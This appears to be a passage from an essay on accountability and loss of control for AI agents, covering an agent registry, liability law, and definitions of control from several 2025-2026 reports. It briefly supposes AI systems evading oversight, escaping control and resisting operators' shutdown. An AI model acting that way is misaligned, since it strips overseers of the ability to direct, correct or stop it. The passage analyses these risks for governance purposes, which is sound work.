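One proposal is a registry in which every agent belongs to an identified legal person, such as a company. Each agent would carry a contract or similar document that software can read. Before the agent acted, software would check the action against that document and the law in force at the time. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

With a registry, the patient could quickly find out which three companies were involved. The registry would not have saved the medicine unless the companies also shared a term about missed deliveries, because each company's actions complied with its own rules. Blycha and colleagues list difficult drafting and participants outside the scheme among the scheme's limits, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

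They also argue that existing law gives companies fewer excuses than they might hope. Courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened, so an agent's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Whether companies should pay for harm even when they were not at fault remains open. Blycha and colleagues warn that such strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they could not manage or insure the risk. Strict moral answerability demands less, since it obliges a person to explain but not to pay.

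### Two ideas of losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, covers a more drastic failure, loss of control. According to ASIS International, the report describes this as a hypothetical situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be expensive or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* includes the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans among the conditions that could lead to loss of control.

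On this approach, people have control as long as somebody can still direct or stop the system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the danger as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly starts from the engineer's idea of control as a feedback loop.

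The philosophical conditions can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a delivery drone loses radio contact and, as its designer intended, lands in an empty field. Nobody can direct or stop it during those few minutes, but its behaviour tracks the designer's concern for people on the ground and traces back to someone who understood the risk and accepted responsibility. In the medicine case, all three firms could have switched off their agents at any moment, but the chain failed both the tracking and tracing conditions.

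*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) covers more of these cases by defining being in control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. People can lose this ability by degrees, and to ordinary AI systems. The patient set a goal and did not achieve it, and so lost some control even though no AI system escaped anyone's command. The definition does not identify who should answer for that loss, however, so a regulator would still need tracing to find out.

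For an AI system that might resist its operators, testing whether they can shut it down is more urgent than testing whether there is a clear record of who was responsible, because the record is little use if nobody can stop the harm. The shutdown test is also easier to carry out. But a regulator who relied on it alone would approve all three firms' agents and would not prevent the next box from warming up in the same van.
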